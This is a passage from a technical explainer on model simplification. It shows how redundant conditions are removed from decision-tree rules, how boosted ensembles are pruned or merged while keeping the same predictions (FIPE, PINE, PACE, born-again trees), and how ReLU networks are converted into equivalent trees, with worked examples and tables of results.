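Each of the two longer rules can lose its condition on x1 or its condition on x2. Removing the x1 condition from both gives "x2 > 50 and x3 ≤ 50" and "x2 ≤ 50 and x3 > 50". All four rules are still needed, with eight conditions in total. Removing the x2 condition from the last rule instead gives "x1 ≤ 50 and x3 > 50". The rule "x1 ≤ 50 and x2 > 50" is then unnecessary, because the first shortened rule covers its inputs when x3 ≤ 50 and the second covers them when x3 > 50. That leaves three rules with six conditions in total. Both sets of rules are exact, and neither can lose another condition, but the second has a quarter fewer conditions.

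A program therefore has to delete one condition at a time and rerun the tests for that rule after each deletion, because deleting every condition flagged in the first round could change the model.

### How much redundancy trained trees contain

To measure redundancy in practice, Siala and colleagues trained trees on datasets from the public UCI repository using two toolkits. Scikit-learn, a Python library, grows a tree greedily, choosing one test at a time, while Interpretable AI's software searches for a tree that is optimal as a whole. They chose settings such as the maximum depth by cross-validation, repeated each run four times, and allowed an hour per tree for the redundancy checks.

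| Trees | Total | Timed out | With local redundancy | Average share of conditions | With global redundancy | Average share of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, classification | 196 | 21 | 123 | 7% | 175 | 33% |
| Interpretable AI, classification | 177 | 0 | 82 | 3% | 135 | 10% |
| scikit-learn, regression | 28 | 8 | 20 | 18% | 0 | 0% |
| Interpretable AI, regression | 28 | 0 | 25 | 15% | 2 | 0% |

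Each average covers only the trees with at least one redundant condition of that kind. This makes no difference for global redundancy in scikit-learn's classification trees, because all 175 trees that finished had some. The 7% average for local redundancy covers 123 trees, and would be about 5% over all 175. For Interpretable AI's classification trees, the averages over all 177 would be about 1% for local redundancy and 8% for global redundancy.

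These figures count conditions that are redundant individually. Since one condition may be redundant only if another in the same rule is kept, at most 33% of the conditions could be deleted together.

Siala and his co-authors conclude that optimal trees tend to be less redundant. The numbers fit this, but the optimal trees were also smaller, averaging 17 rules compared with 35 for scikit-learn's classification trees, so size could explain some of the difference. Greedy splitting may also contribute, because scikit-learn chooses splits that make the classes less mixed, even if both new leaves predict the same class. The test that separates those leaves is then globally redundant in both rules.

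Regression trees, which predict a number, have almost no global redundancy because their leaves rarely have the same output. Scikit-learn's regression trees had on average 70 rules with 69 different outputs, while its classification trees had 35 rules and three outputs. The results for classification trees therefore depend on preserving only the class. Many trees also store a confidence at each leaf, and most of the global redundancy would probably disappear if that had to be preserved too.

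### The features that guarantee one prediction

To see why a tree classified an input the way it did, a reader would normally look at the input's path through the tree. Even if the tree is as small as possible, that path can include features that had no bearing on the result. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) compares paths with what are now called abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set would lose that guarantee.

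One of their examples is from a textbook by Zhou. The tree classifies points on a plane as crosses or circles, using two thresholds:

- If y > 0.73, the point is a cross.
- If y ≤ 0.73 and x > 0.64, it is a cross.
- If y ≤ 0.73 and x ≤ 0.64, it is a circle.

The point x = 0.8, y = 0.5 reaches the second leaf, so its path has conditions on both features. But the only leaf for circles requires x to be at most 0.64, so x > 0.64 is enough to guarantee a cross. The value of y alone is not enough, since a point with y = 0.5 and x = 0.3 is a circle. (An appendix to the paper swaps x and y here, but the main text is correct.) Guaranteeing a circle requires conditions on both features.

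The same reasoning works for larger trees. Every leaf with a different class must contradict at least one of the conditions that the explanation keeps. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, apply this to a published tree that looks at five squares of a tic-tac-toe board. One path to class 1 tests all five:

- the center is not X
- the top left is not X
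- the bottom right is X
- the bottom left is not X
- the top right is X

Only three leaves predict class 0. One requires the bottom right not to be X, and the other two require the top right not to be X. Keeping the conditions that both corners are X rules out all three leaves, so the explanation needs only those two squares instead of five.

A program can find such an explanation by going through the features on the path one at a time. It lets each feature take any value and checks whether a leaf with a different class becomes reachable. If so, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise, it remains free while the program checks the rest. This takes polynomial time and needs no SAT solver, because each check only compares the ranges of values that two paths allow. In the 2020 experiments, a version that used a solver was generally at least ten times slower.

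The order matters here as well, since a path can have several explanations. In a tree for the coil2000 dataset, one path of length 10 had 39 explanations, each with two to four features. The one-at-a-time procedure finds an explanation that cannot lose any more features, but another explanation may have fewer. Finding the smallest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### How long a path can be compared with its explanation

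For some functions, every possible tree has unnecessarily long paths. One example is the function that outputs "yes" if at least one of m yes-or-no features is "yes". Izza and colleagues show that any tree for this function must test the features one after another, stopping at the first "yes". The longest path to a "yes" output contains m − 1 features that are "no" followed by one that is "yes", although that last feature alone is enough to determine the output. Zhou's tree is the case with m = 2.

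The "yes" paths have lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on up to m, for a total of m(m + 1)/2 conditions. Written as separate rules, they need only one condition each. With ten features, the "yes" paths have 55 conditions and the shortened rules have 10. The single path to "no" still needs all ten conditions.

Redundant paths are also common in trained trees. In 2020, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with Interpretable AI's software, limited to a depth of six, and with ITI, which builds trees incrementally. On average, 32.1% of the paths in Interpretable AI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's contained at least one unnecessary feature. One of the most extreme results was a tree for evaluating cars, in which 86% of the 22 paths were redundant. Those paths covered 89% of all possible inputs, though this figure counts every combination of values equally, however rare it is in practice.

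In contrast, Interpretable AI's tree for handwritten digits had no redundant paths, and 1% of the paths in its tree for letters were redundant. These trees have 10 and 26 classes, so a path's neighbors are less likely to predict the same class. Siala and his co-authors also found lower global redundancy in trees with more classes, although the correlation was only moderate.

These percentages are shares of paths, so they are not comparable with the 10% that Siala and his co-authors report for Interpretable AI's trees, which is a share of conditions. A path with one unnecessary feature out of six counts fully as a redundant path but adds only one redundant condition.

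Trees trained to be optimal can still have this problem. In the 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues examined published trees from OSDT and GOSDT, two programs that search for accurate trees with few leaves, and found that 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant. They also checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and each had at least one redundant path.

Deep trees had the largest reductions. In a tree for thyroid data, one path of length 40 had explanations with only five or six features. Part of that difference arises because ITI's deep trees often test the same feature several times along a path.

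### Turning explanations into a shorter model

An explanation gives a person less to read about one decision without changing the tree. In the loan tree, "income > 80,000" fully explains why someone with an income of 90,000 and a debt of 20,000 got a loan. The tree still needs its top test at 40,000 because it decides the outcome for other applicants.

Explanations can also replace the whole tree if they are stated as thresholds. The 2020 definition fixes features at their values for one input. For this applicant, it would show only that an income of exactly 90,000 guarantees approval, which is useless as a general rule. The 2022 paper therefore introduces path explanations, which keep the conditions from the path, such as "income > 80,000".

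If path explanations replace all the paths, the resulting rules give every input the same class as the tree. Each shortened rule still covers all the inputs on its old path, and any inputs it adds are ones to which the tree gives the same class. Zhou's tree becomes:

- If y > 0.73, the point is a cross.
- If x > 0.64, it is a cross.
- If y ≤ 0.73 and x ≤ 0.64, it is a circle.

These rules no longer form a tree, because a point with x = 0.8 and y = 0.9 meets the first two. Shortening a tree's rules without changing its predictions never makes rules with different classes overlap, so any rule that fits a point gives the right class.

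However, overlapping rules lose some convenient properties of trees. In a tree, the shares of inputs that reach each leaf add up to 100%, and changing the class at one leaf affects only the inputs that reach it. If someone changed the second rule above to "circle", points with y > 0.73 and x > 0.64 would get contradictory answers.

A prediction's confidence can also become ambiguous. In a small tree from the 2020 paper that predicts whether people will play tennis, overcast weather guarantees a "yes" whatever the humidity. But the "yes" leaves have different confidences, 83.3% in one of them, so the shortened rule "if overcast, yes" has no single confidence. If the leaves contain numbers that a larger model adds up, as in a boosted ensemble, an input that meets two rules would be counted twice.

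Avoiding overlap can make rules longer. The region of crosses in Zhou's example is L-shaped, and two rules can cover it without overlapping only if one of them has an extra condition. Izza and colleagues prove that a tree has no redundant paths only if its rules are as short as possible and don't overlap. They argue that few functions allow such rules.

Siala and colleagues also tested Orange and Boomer, two toolkits that learn rules directly instead of building trees. The average share of redundant conditions in their rules rounds to 0%. But among pairs of rules with different outputs, 50% of Orange's and 99% of Boomer's overlapped, meaning that some possible input meets both rules. Boomer's overlap is intentional, since it combines many rules to make a prediction.

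When rules conflict like this, meeting one rule no longer guarantees the output, and the redundancy tests become less reliable. The tests ensure that each output's rules cover the same inputs as before, but the number of rules covering each input can change. Suppose the rules vote, and an applicant meets one rule for approval and one for rejection. Deleting a globally redundant condition could make a second approval rule apply to that applicant and turn the tie into an approval.

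Explanations based on sampling can contradict each other in a similar way. Anchors, a popular method, explains individual predictions of any model with short rules that hold for most sampled inputs. Siala and his co-authors collected these rules for 12 models that predicted income, reoffending or loan defaults. Between 0.25% and 9.38% of the pairs of rules with different predictions conflicted, depending on the model. Two abductive explanations for different predictions of the same model cannot conflict in this way, because an input that met both would have two classes.

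## Boosted ensembles: adding up thresholds and removing trees

Many models for tabular data consist of hundreds of decision trees. Boosting trains the trees one after another, each to reduce the errors left by the trees before it, and adds up their outputs, so a path through one tree gives only part of the score. Checking each tree separately for redundant conditions is not enough, because one tree can cancel the effect of a condition in another.

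### Adding up one-split trees

The simplest boosted ensembles use stumps, which are trees with a single test. A stump that outputs a when x is at most t, and b when x is above t, is the same as a constant a plus a contribution of b − a for passing t. A sum of stumps is therefore one constant plus a contribution for each threshold that the input passes. Three rules simplify this sum without changing the score of any input in the domain:

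- If several stumps share a threshold on the same feature, add up their contributions.
- If the total for a threshold is zero, delete the threshold.
- If every input in the domain passes a threshold, add its contribution to the constant and delete the threshold. If no input passes it, just delete it.

For example, suppose a model has a constant of −1 and five stumps that all test x:

| Threshold | Contributions | Total |
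|---|---|---|
| x > 3 | +2 and +1.5 | +3.5 |
| x > 5 | +0.5 and −0.5 | 0 |
| x > 7 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The threshold at 5 can be removed because its two stumps change the score there by opposite amounts, which cancel. The score is −1 up to 3, 2.5 between 3 and 7, and 3 above 7. The thresholds at 3 and 7 are both needed to keep the score the same, because it jumps at each.

Suppose the model predicts "yes" when the score is above 0. The threshold at 7 raises the score from 2.5 to 3 but never changes its sign, so the single rule "if x > 3, then yes" preserves the class. Deleting the threshold at 7 would still change the score, which matters to anyone who uses it. Many boosted classifiers convert a score s into a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which gives 92.4% for a score of 2.5 and 95.3% for a score of 3. If x never exceeds 6 in the input domain, the threshold at 7 is redundant for the score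 as well.

A second feature can make the threshold at 7 necessary again. If the model also subtracts 2.7 when y > 10, the score for those inputs is −0.2 when x is between 3 and 7 and 0.3 when x is above 7, so the threshold at 7 decides the class. Checking whether a threshold affects the score takes one addition, but checking whether it affects the class requires finding out whether the other features can bring the score close enough to zero for the threshold to change its sign. With n yes-or-no features there can be 2ⁿ different totals, and the problem becomes a form of subset-sum, which is NP-complete.

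After merging, a feature with N distinct thresholds needs only N + 1 values, however many stumps test it. The ensemble becomes one step function per feature, as Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*. (Neural additive models have the same form, with a small network in place of each step function.)

Merging works best when features take few values, because the stumps then have few thresholds to choose from. On a continuous feature, one stump may test x > 3.01 and another x > 3.02, which cannot be merged exactly. Nakamura and Sakurada (2022), in *Simplification of Forest Classifiers and Regressors by Sharing Branching Conditions*, replace such thresholds with shared ones. For each threshold, they find the interval within which it can move without sending any of the given data points down a different branch. They then look for the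 smallest set of numbers that includes at least one from every interval. For example, if the intervals are 2 to 4, 3 to 6 and 5 to 8, the numbers 3.5 and 5.5 can replace all three thresholds. The output stays the same on the given data but can change for inputs that fall between an old threshold and its replacement. *Boosted Trees on a Diet* (2025) addresses the same problem during training by penalizing features and thresholds that earlier trees have not used.

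### Why deeper trees resist merging

In a tree with two tests, the effect of passing one threshold can depend on the other feature. Suppose a tree adds 4 if x > 3 and y > 10, and 0 otherwise. Raising x past 3 then changes the score by 4 if y > 10 and by 0 if not. Now suppose a second tree subtracts 4 if x > 3 and y > 12. The two trees share the threshold at 3, but their contributions do not fully cancel, because the 4 remains where x > 3 and y is above 10 but not above 12.

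Yang and colleagues handle this by collecting all leaves that depend on the same pair of features into one table, all leaves that depend on the same three features into a three-dimensional table, and so on. The conversion preserves the score, but the tables grow quickly. With ten thresholds per feature, a table for one feature has 11 values, a table for two has 121, for three 1,331, and for four 14,641. In a tree of depth d, a leaf can depend on up to d features.

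The tables are also not unique, because an amount that depends only on x can sit in the table for x or in the table for x and y. Yang and colleagues settle this by repeatedly moving the row and column averages out of the larger table and into the smaller ones. If all four combinations count equally, the tree that adds 4 becomes a constant of 1 plus three terms:

- +1 if x > 3, otherwise −1
- +1 if y > 10, otherwise −1
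- +1 if both conditions hold or neither does, otherwise −1

The total is 4 when both conditions hold and 0 in the other three cases, as before. Yang and colleagues limit their method to trees of depth three because tables for four or more features are hard and sometimes impossible to process.

### Removing whole trees

Even if thresholds in deeper trees do not merge, it may be possible to remove entire trees. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called Functionally Identical Pruning of Ensembles (FIPE). FIPE changes the weights of the trees but not their thresholds or leaves, and any tree whose new weight is zero can be removed.

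Let tree m have weight α_m and give class c the score h_m(x, c) for an input x. The ensemble predicts the class with the largest total Σ α_m h_m(x, c). FIPE looks for new weights w_m, none of them negative and as many as possible zero, that lead to the same predicted class for every input. Since there are infinitely many inputs, it alternates between two optimization problems:

1. Start with any finite set of inputs, such as the training data.
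2. The pruner finds sparse weights that reproduce the original classes on this set.
3. The oracle searches the whole input space for inputs on which the original and the pruned ensemble predict different classes.
4. If the oracle finds any, add them to the set and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

For each input x_i in the set, let c_i be the class that the original ensemble predicts. The pruner requires, for every other class c,

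Σ w_m (h_m(x_i, c_i) − h_m(x_i, c)) ≥ 1.

Class c_i wins if the difference is above 0. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes the winner, so the pruner can require a difference of at least 1 instead, which is easier for an optimization program to handle.

The pruner has two versions. The exact version gives each tree a yes-or-no variable for whether it stays, and minimizes the number that stay. The fast version minimizes the sum of the weights, which is a linear program that standard software solves quickly. Its solution usually has many zero weights, though not always as many as possible. Both versions give the same guarantee about the predicted class.

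The oracle goes through the classes in pairs. For classes y and c, it considers the inputs that the original ensemble puts in y and maximizes

Σ w_m (h_m(x, c) − h_m(x, y)).

If the maximum is positive, the pruned ensemble scores c above y for some input, and the two ensembles disagree on that input. If the maximum is not positive for any pair, they agree on every input. The oracle searches over combinations of leaves, one from each tree, instead of over input values. Its constraints rule out combinations that no input can reach, such as passing x > 7 in one tree and failing x > 3 in another.

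A small example shows how the pruner and the oracle interact. Suppose three stumps vote "yes" when x is above a threshold and "no" otherwise. Stump A has threshold 3 and weight 3, stump B has threshold 5 and weight 1, and stump C has threshold 7 and weight 1. A always outvotes the other two, so the ensemble outputs "yes" exactly when x > 3. If the starting set contains x = 2 and x = 6, A and B each match the ensemble on both points, and the pruner might keep only B. The oracle then finds x = 4, where the ensemble outputs "yes" and B outputs "no". Once x = 4 is added to the set, A is the only single stump that matches the ensemble on all three points, so the pruner keeps A. The oracle finds no further disagreement, and the loop ends.

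The loop always ends, because inputs that reach the same leaf in every tree all get the same class. There are finitely many such groups of inputs, and the oracle never returns an input from a group already represented in the set. For 50 stumps, the resulting upper bound is 2⁵⁰ rounds, or about a quadrillion, but in experiments with that many stumps, oracle calls averaged between 2 and 57, depending on the dataset.

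Finding the smallest pruned ensemble is NP-hard in general. The proof uses a construction from *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020). The construction turns any instance of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem in logic, into an ensemble that predicts "false" everywhere exactly when the instance has no solution. A program that could always find the smallest pruned ensemble quickly would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

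### How many trees FIPE removes

Emine and colleagues tested FIPE on AdaBoost, an early boosting method in which each tree casts a weighted vote. Each ensemble has 50 trees, all of them stumps. The figures are averages over five ways of splitting the data.

| Dataset | Stumps kept | Seconds, exact version | Seconds, fast version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-Cancer | 20 | 166 | 13 |
| COMPAS | 13 | 72 | 14 |
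| ELEC2 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| FICO | 16 | 456 | 30 |
| HTRU2 | 9 | 25 | 26 |
| House-16H | 35 | 643 | 235 |
| Ionosphere | 27 | 4,475 | 132 |
| Pima-Diabetes | 25 | 189 | 16 |
| PoL | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| Seeds | 9 (fast version: 10) | 5 | 4 |
| Spambase | 26 | 765 | 118 |

Fidelity on the test data was 100% in every case, as the guarantee requires. Three earlier pruning methods designed for accuracy had much lower fidelity when set to keep as many trees as FIPE. For ensembles of 100 stumps, they agreed with the original on 37% to 88% of test inputs on average.

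FIPE guarantees that the pruned ensemble predicts the same class as the original, but not that it gives the same score. In one ensemble of 200 stumps trained on FICO, a credit-risk dataset, FIPE raised a stump's weight from about 30 to about 1,300. A bank could switch to the pruned ensemble without changing any decision if it only approves or rejects applicants, but not if it ranks them by score or uses the score to set interest rates.

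Larger ensembles contain a higher share of unnecessary stumps. With 1,000 stumps, the fast version kept an average of 79. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, it kept 13 whether the original had 50 stumps or 1,000. On FICO, it kept 18 for every size from 100 upward. The merging rules can explain the 13 and 18. COMPAS has 12 features and FICO has 17, all of them yes-or-no, so each feature has only one possible threshold. Any number of stumps therefore adds up to at most one term per feature plus a constant, which makes 13 terms for COMPAS and 18 for FICO. Merging stumps in this way would also preserve the score, apart from its overall scale.

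Far fewer trees can be removed when the trees are deeper. With 50 trees from XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, the fast version kept 33% of stumps but 77% of trees of depth three. With 200 trees, it kept 19% of stumps and 64% of trees of depth three. The gap between the fast and exact versions also widens as depth increases. On COMPAS with 50 XGBoost trees of depth three, the exact version kept 14 trees and took over an hour, while the fast version kept 25 and took 43 seconds. On House-16H, a dataset about house prices, even the exact version removed only one of the 50 trees.

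Approximate methods can shrink such ensembles far more. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) compresses ensembles of 500 trees of depth seven by a median factor of 190, with a median loss of 0.8% in R², the share of variation in the data that a model explains. But the compressed models do not exactly reproduce the original's output, and they still contain hundreds of rules, so they are not meant to be read.

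### Replacing the ensemble with one tree

A reader of a pruned ensemble must still add up the outputs of several trees. Vidal and colleagues replace the whole ensemble with what they call a born-again tree, the smallest single decision tree that predicts the same class as the ensemble for every input. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) groups this approach with FIPE because both require identical predictions on all inputs.

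The method starts by cutting each feature at every threshold that occurs anywhere in the ensemble. This divides the input space into boxes, and the predicted class is constant within each one. The smallest depth for any block of neighboring boxes then follows from the smallest depths of its parts:

- If all the boxes in the block have the same class, one leaf is enough and the depth is 0.
- Otherwise, try every possible cut through the block. The depth for a cut is 1 plus the larger of the depths on its two sides. Keep the cut with the smallest result.

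The program stores each result so that it solves each block only once. In the example with thresholds at 3, 5 and 7, this method finds the single test x > 3 without a separate merging step. However, the number of blocks grows quickly with the number of features. Four features with five thresholds each give 6⁴ = 1,296 boxes and 21⁴ = 194,481 blocks, while ten features with five thresholds each give about 60 million boxes and 17 trillion blocks. Vidal and colleagues prove several shortcuts that reduce the search, but the problem is NP-hard.

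The tests used random forests, which train their trees independently and combine their predictions by voting. Each forest had ten trees of depth at most three, and continuous features had at most ten distinct values. The table shows the average number of leaves.

| Dataset | All ten trees together | One tree, smallest depth | One tree, fewest leaves | Smallest-depth tree after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
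| Breast-Cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| FICO | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Pima-Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

On three of the six datasets, an exact tree can have fewer leaves than the forest. On the other three it needs at least three times as many, and on Breast-Cancer almost 15 times as many. A single prediction is still fairly easy to follow, since the trees with the smallest depth need at most 9.3 tests on average, but the Breast-Cancer tree has 890 paths, too many for a person to read.

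The last column comes from deleting every split that has no training data on one side. Many of these splits concern unlikely or impossible inputs, such as a pregnant man. The trimmed trees are small and about as accurate as the forests (80.3% on average, compared with 80.4%), but no longer equivalent to them. Vidal and colleagues report the trimmed trees' accuracy but not their fidelity.

Some ensembles have no small equivalent tree. For example, an ensemble of 11 stumps, each voting for the value of a different yes-or-no feature, outputs "yes" if at least six features are "yes". In an equivalent tree, a path that ends in "yes" has to check six features that are "yes", so each of the 462 ways to choose six features needs its own leaf. The same applies to "no", so the tree needs at least 924 leaves.

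A decision diagram avoids much of this repetition. It works like a tree, except that different branches can lead to the same node. For the vote among 11 features, each node only has to represent the number of "yes" and "no" values so far, so the diagram needs 36 test nodes. *Large Random Forests* (Gossen and Steffen, 2019) merges entire forests into one such diagram. It adds one tree at a time and stores the number of votes for each class at the end points, because the winning class alone is not enough to combine results correctly. If one group of three trees votes 2 to 1 for "yes" and another votes 3 to 0 for "no", the combined result is "no", but the two winners alone would suggest a tie.

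Once all the trees are in, the program replaces the vote counts with the winning class, so the diagram preserves only the class from then on. End points with different counts but the same winning class become identical, and parts of the diagram collapse. Finally, Gossen and Steffen delete the branches that no input can reach. They found that the diagrams did not scale to large forests without this step.

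### Leaving out implausible inputs

FIPE must preserve the predicted class even for inputs that cannot occur. *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) gives an example from COMPAS, where separate yes-or-no features record whether a defendant has no prior offenses and whether they have more than three. The data format allows both to be true. FIPE may keep a tree only because removing it would change the predicted class for such an input.

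PINE uses the same loop as FIPE but restricts the oracle to plausible inputs. It estimates how likely each combination of feature values is, using a simple statistical model in which each feature depends directly on at most one other. It then uses held-out data to choose a likelihood cut-off so that a new input from the same source falls in the plausible region with probability at least 1 − α. Within that region, the pruned ensemble always predicts the same class as the original.

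On 12 datasets with 30 XGBoost trees of depth two, FIPE removed an average of 35% of the trees. PINE removed 45% with α = 0.05 and 68% with α = 0.8, with average test fidelity of 99.96% and 99.15%, respectively. With α = 0.8, however, the guarantee only has to cover a fifth of future inputs, so most of the measured fidelity is not guaranteed. Depth is an obstacle here too, as the share of trees PINE removed at α = 0.8 fell from 67% at depth two to 34% at depth five, where it removed almost nothing on half of the datasets.

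Known facts about the features would exclude impossible inputs more strictly. FIPE's oracle already includes one such fact, that a categorical feature has exactly one value. Adding the rule that nobody has both zero prior offenses and more than three would keep the guarantee exact for every real defendant, including unusual ones whom a statistical model might classify as implausible.

Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, also allow the oracle to ignore inputs where the original ensemble's winning class has only a small lead. A random forest of 100 trees trained on FICO was pruned to 58 trees when it had to match the original everywhere, and to three when it could ignore inputs with a lead of 0.1 or less. The three-tree ensemble may therefore disagree with the original on these borderline inputs.

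The main new step in PACE is to add trees before removing any. The program trains each new tree on the inputs that most restrict the current weights, and adds the tree if doing so lowers the sum of the weights. When no new tree lowers the sum, the program prunes the enlarged ensemble. Akkerman and colleagues compared PACE with FIPE on AdaBoost ensembles of 50 stumps, requiring both methods to preserve the class for all inputs. On COMPAS, FICO and Breast-Cancer, the two methods needed the same number of trees. PACE needed one tree on Pima-Diabetes, compared with 23 for FIPE, and one on ELEC2, compared with 18 for FIPE.

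Those single trees must be larger than the stumps they replace. If one threshold determined the class, one of the original stumps would already test it, and FIPE would have kept only that stump. The number of trees is therefore a poor measure of how much a person would have to read, since the one remaining tree could have many leaves. Akkerman and colleagues suggest that future versions minimize the number of nodes or leaves instead.

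## Larger ReLU networks as trees of weighted tests

Any ReLU network with several inputs can be converted into a tree of weighted tests, like the one for Aytekin's half-moon network. The conversion uses effective weights just as it does with one input. Each path fixes which hidden units are on or off (the activation pattern) and ends at a leaf that holds a linear function of the features for each output.

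Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, prove that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree of this kind that gives the same output score for every input. With n hidden units, the tree can have up to 2ⁿ leaves, one for each pattern of active and inactive units. That is 4,096 leaves for 12 units and over a billion for 30. Some of these patterns cannot occur for any input, and Villani and McBurney describe finding and storing the possible ones as a challenge.

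### A dead branch with two inputs

Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, print the weights of a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs and three hidden units, labeled here as A, B and C, with the sums

A = −2.7x1 − 0.8x2 − 0.4
B = 0.2x1 + 2x2 + 0.6
C = x1 − 0.1x2 + 1.2

The output is 1.4 − 2 max(0, A) − 2.4 max(0, B) + 1.2 max(0, C). (One formula in the paper has −0.6 in B, but the paper's calculation uses +0.6.) At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.5, A, B and C are −1.35, −0.3 and 1.75. Only C is on, so the output is 1.4 + 1.2 × 1.75 = 3.5. The leaf for this pattern has the function 1.2x1 − 0.12x2 + 2.84, which also gives 3.5.

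Orfanos and Lelis follow only this one path, but the weights are enough to check the other seven. Multiplying the sums by suitable numbers and adding them makes x1 and x2 cancel:

202A + 107B + 524C = 612.2.

This holds for every input. If A, B and C were all zero or negative, the left side could not be positive, so no input turns all three units off and that leaf is unreachable. The other seven leaves are reachable, because three lines that form a triangle divide the plane into seven regions.

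A computer can find dead branches with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum under conditions on other weighted sums. The check works as follows:

1. Collect the outcomes of all the tests on the path so far, along with the limits of the input domain.
2. Find the smallest and largest values that the next unit's sum can take under these conditions.
3. If the largest value is not above zero, the unit is always off. If the smallest value is above zero, it is always on. In both cases, delete the test and keep only the branch that inputs can reach.
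4. Otherwise keep the test, and add its outcome to the conditions on each branch.

For example, when A and B are both off, the smallest possible value of C is 612.2/524, or about 1.17. C is therefore always on in this case, and its test can be removed.

Restricting the input domain can make the tree much smaller. If x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, A is at most −0.4, B is at least 0.6 and C is at least 1.1. Every input then has the same activation pattern, so the tree reduces to the single function 0.72x1 − 4.92x2 + 1.4.

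Other reductions are possible if only the class must be preserved. Suppose the network answers "yes" when its output is above zero. Whenever C is off, 202A + 107B is at least 612.2, so A or B is large enough to push the output below −4.6. The three reachable leaves with C off therefore always answer "no", so the rule "if x1 − 0.1x2 ≤ −1.2, then no" can replace them. This rule is hard to see in the tree because the tree tests C last.

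With yes-or-no features, a linear program can fail to detect dead branches. If a path requires x1 + x2 to be between 0.5 and 0.9, no combination of zeros and ones satisfies it, but the program accepts x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0. Keeping such a branch makes the tree larger but not wrong. Ruling out fractions requires integer programming, which is NP-hard in general.

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) uses linear programs to remove impossible paths from a trained tree of weighted tests. The method also deletes tests whose weights are all close to zero, which can change some outputs. If only one feature in a test has a non-negligible weight, the test becomes an ordinary threshold on that feature.

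### Trees for neural network controllers

It is wasteful to build all 2ⁿ branches and then delete most of them. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, create only branches that some input can reach. Their networks control simple simulated machines, and the aim is to prove that a controller will reach its goal. At each node, the algorithm applies the first of these rules that fits:

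- If a hidden unit can still be either on or off for the inputs that reach the node, split on that unit, starting with the earliest layer.
- If every unit is settled but different actions can still have the highest output, split on the difference between two of those outputs.
- Otherwise, create a leaf with the winning action.

Linear programs check whether both sides of a possible split contain any inputs. Chang and colleagues prove that the tree chooses the same action as the network for every input. The leaves store only the action, so the conversion preserves the class but not the score.

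In their two-input example, a single hidden unit computes max(0, v), where v is the second input. The outputs for actions 1, 2 and 3 are 0.001, 0 and max(0, v), and ties go to the action with the lowest number. The tree first tests whether v is above 0 and, if so, whether it is above 0.001. Two of the three leaves, those for v at or below 0.001, choose action 1, so the test at 0 is redundant. The network is therefore equivalent to a single threshold rule that chooses action 3 if v is above 0.001 and action 1 otherwise.

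The number of reachable branches depends strongly on the number of inputs. With two inputs, each first-layer unit splits the plane along a line, and n lines create at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. The next layer can divide each of those regions in the same way. The table applies the general form of this bound, which Chang and colleagues use in their proof, to networks with two hidden layers.

| Inputs | Most activation patterns, layers of 8 units | Most activation patterns, layers of 32 units |
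|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,369 | 279,841 |
| 4 | 26,569 | 1.7 billion |
| 32 or more | 65,536 (all 2¹⁶) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ (all 2⁶⁴) |

If the numbers of inputs, layers and outputs are fixed, the tree's size grows only polynomially with layer width. But once a network has at least as many inputs as units per layer, the bound no longer rules out any patterns.

Chang and colleagues tested the conversion on two standard control problems. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, and the inputs are its position and velocity. In CartPole, a moving cart has to balance a pole, and there are four inputs. Every conversion took less than 60 seconds. Tree size increased faster with network size in CartPole, which they attribute to the larger number of inputs.

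Step-by-step verification was up to 21 times faster with the trees than with the networks for MountainCar, and up to twice as fast for CartPole. When the program had to verify a whole run at once within 60,000 seconds, it could handle up to 38 steps for a MountainCar network with one hidden unit and up to 64 for the equivalent three-leaf tree. On CartPole, it could handle no more than 10 steps with either form. The trees take longer to compute an action as the network gets deeper, so Chang and colleagues suggest verifying the tree but running the network.

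### From ECDT to RENTT

*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) introduced an earlier exact method, ECDT, which converts a ReLU classifier into a tree layer by layer. It also introduced a less exact alternative, Extended C-Net, which learns a tree from the last hidden layer to the outputs and uses the network's weights to translate the tree's tests back to the inputs. In the paper's experiments, ECDT had higher fidelity and Extended C-Net produced more compact trees.

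Monke and colleagues designed RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation) to handle larger networks. It starts from a set of data:

1. Run every sample through the first hidden layer and record which units are on.
2. Create nodes only for the patterns that occur, and store the samples that reach each node.
3. Compute the effective weights that each pattern gives the next layer.
4. Repeat this for the remaining layers, and store the final linear function in each leaf.

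The theory also covers convolutional networks, which are common for images, and recurrent networks, which process sequences. The published program handles only fully connected networks.

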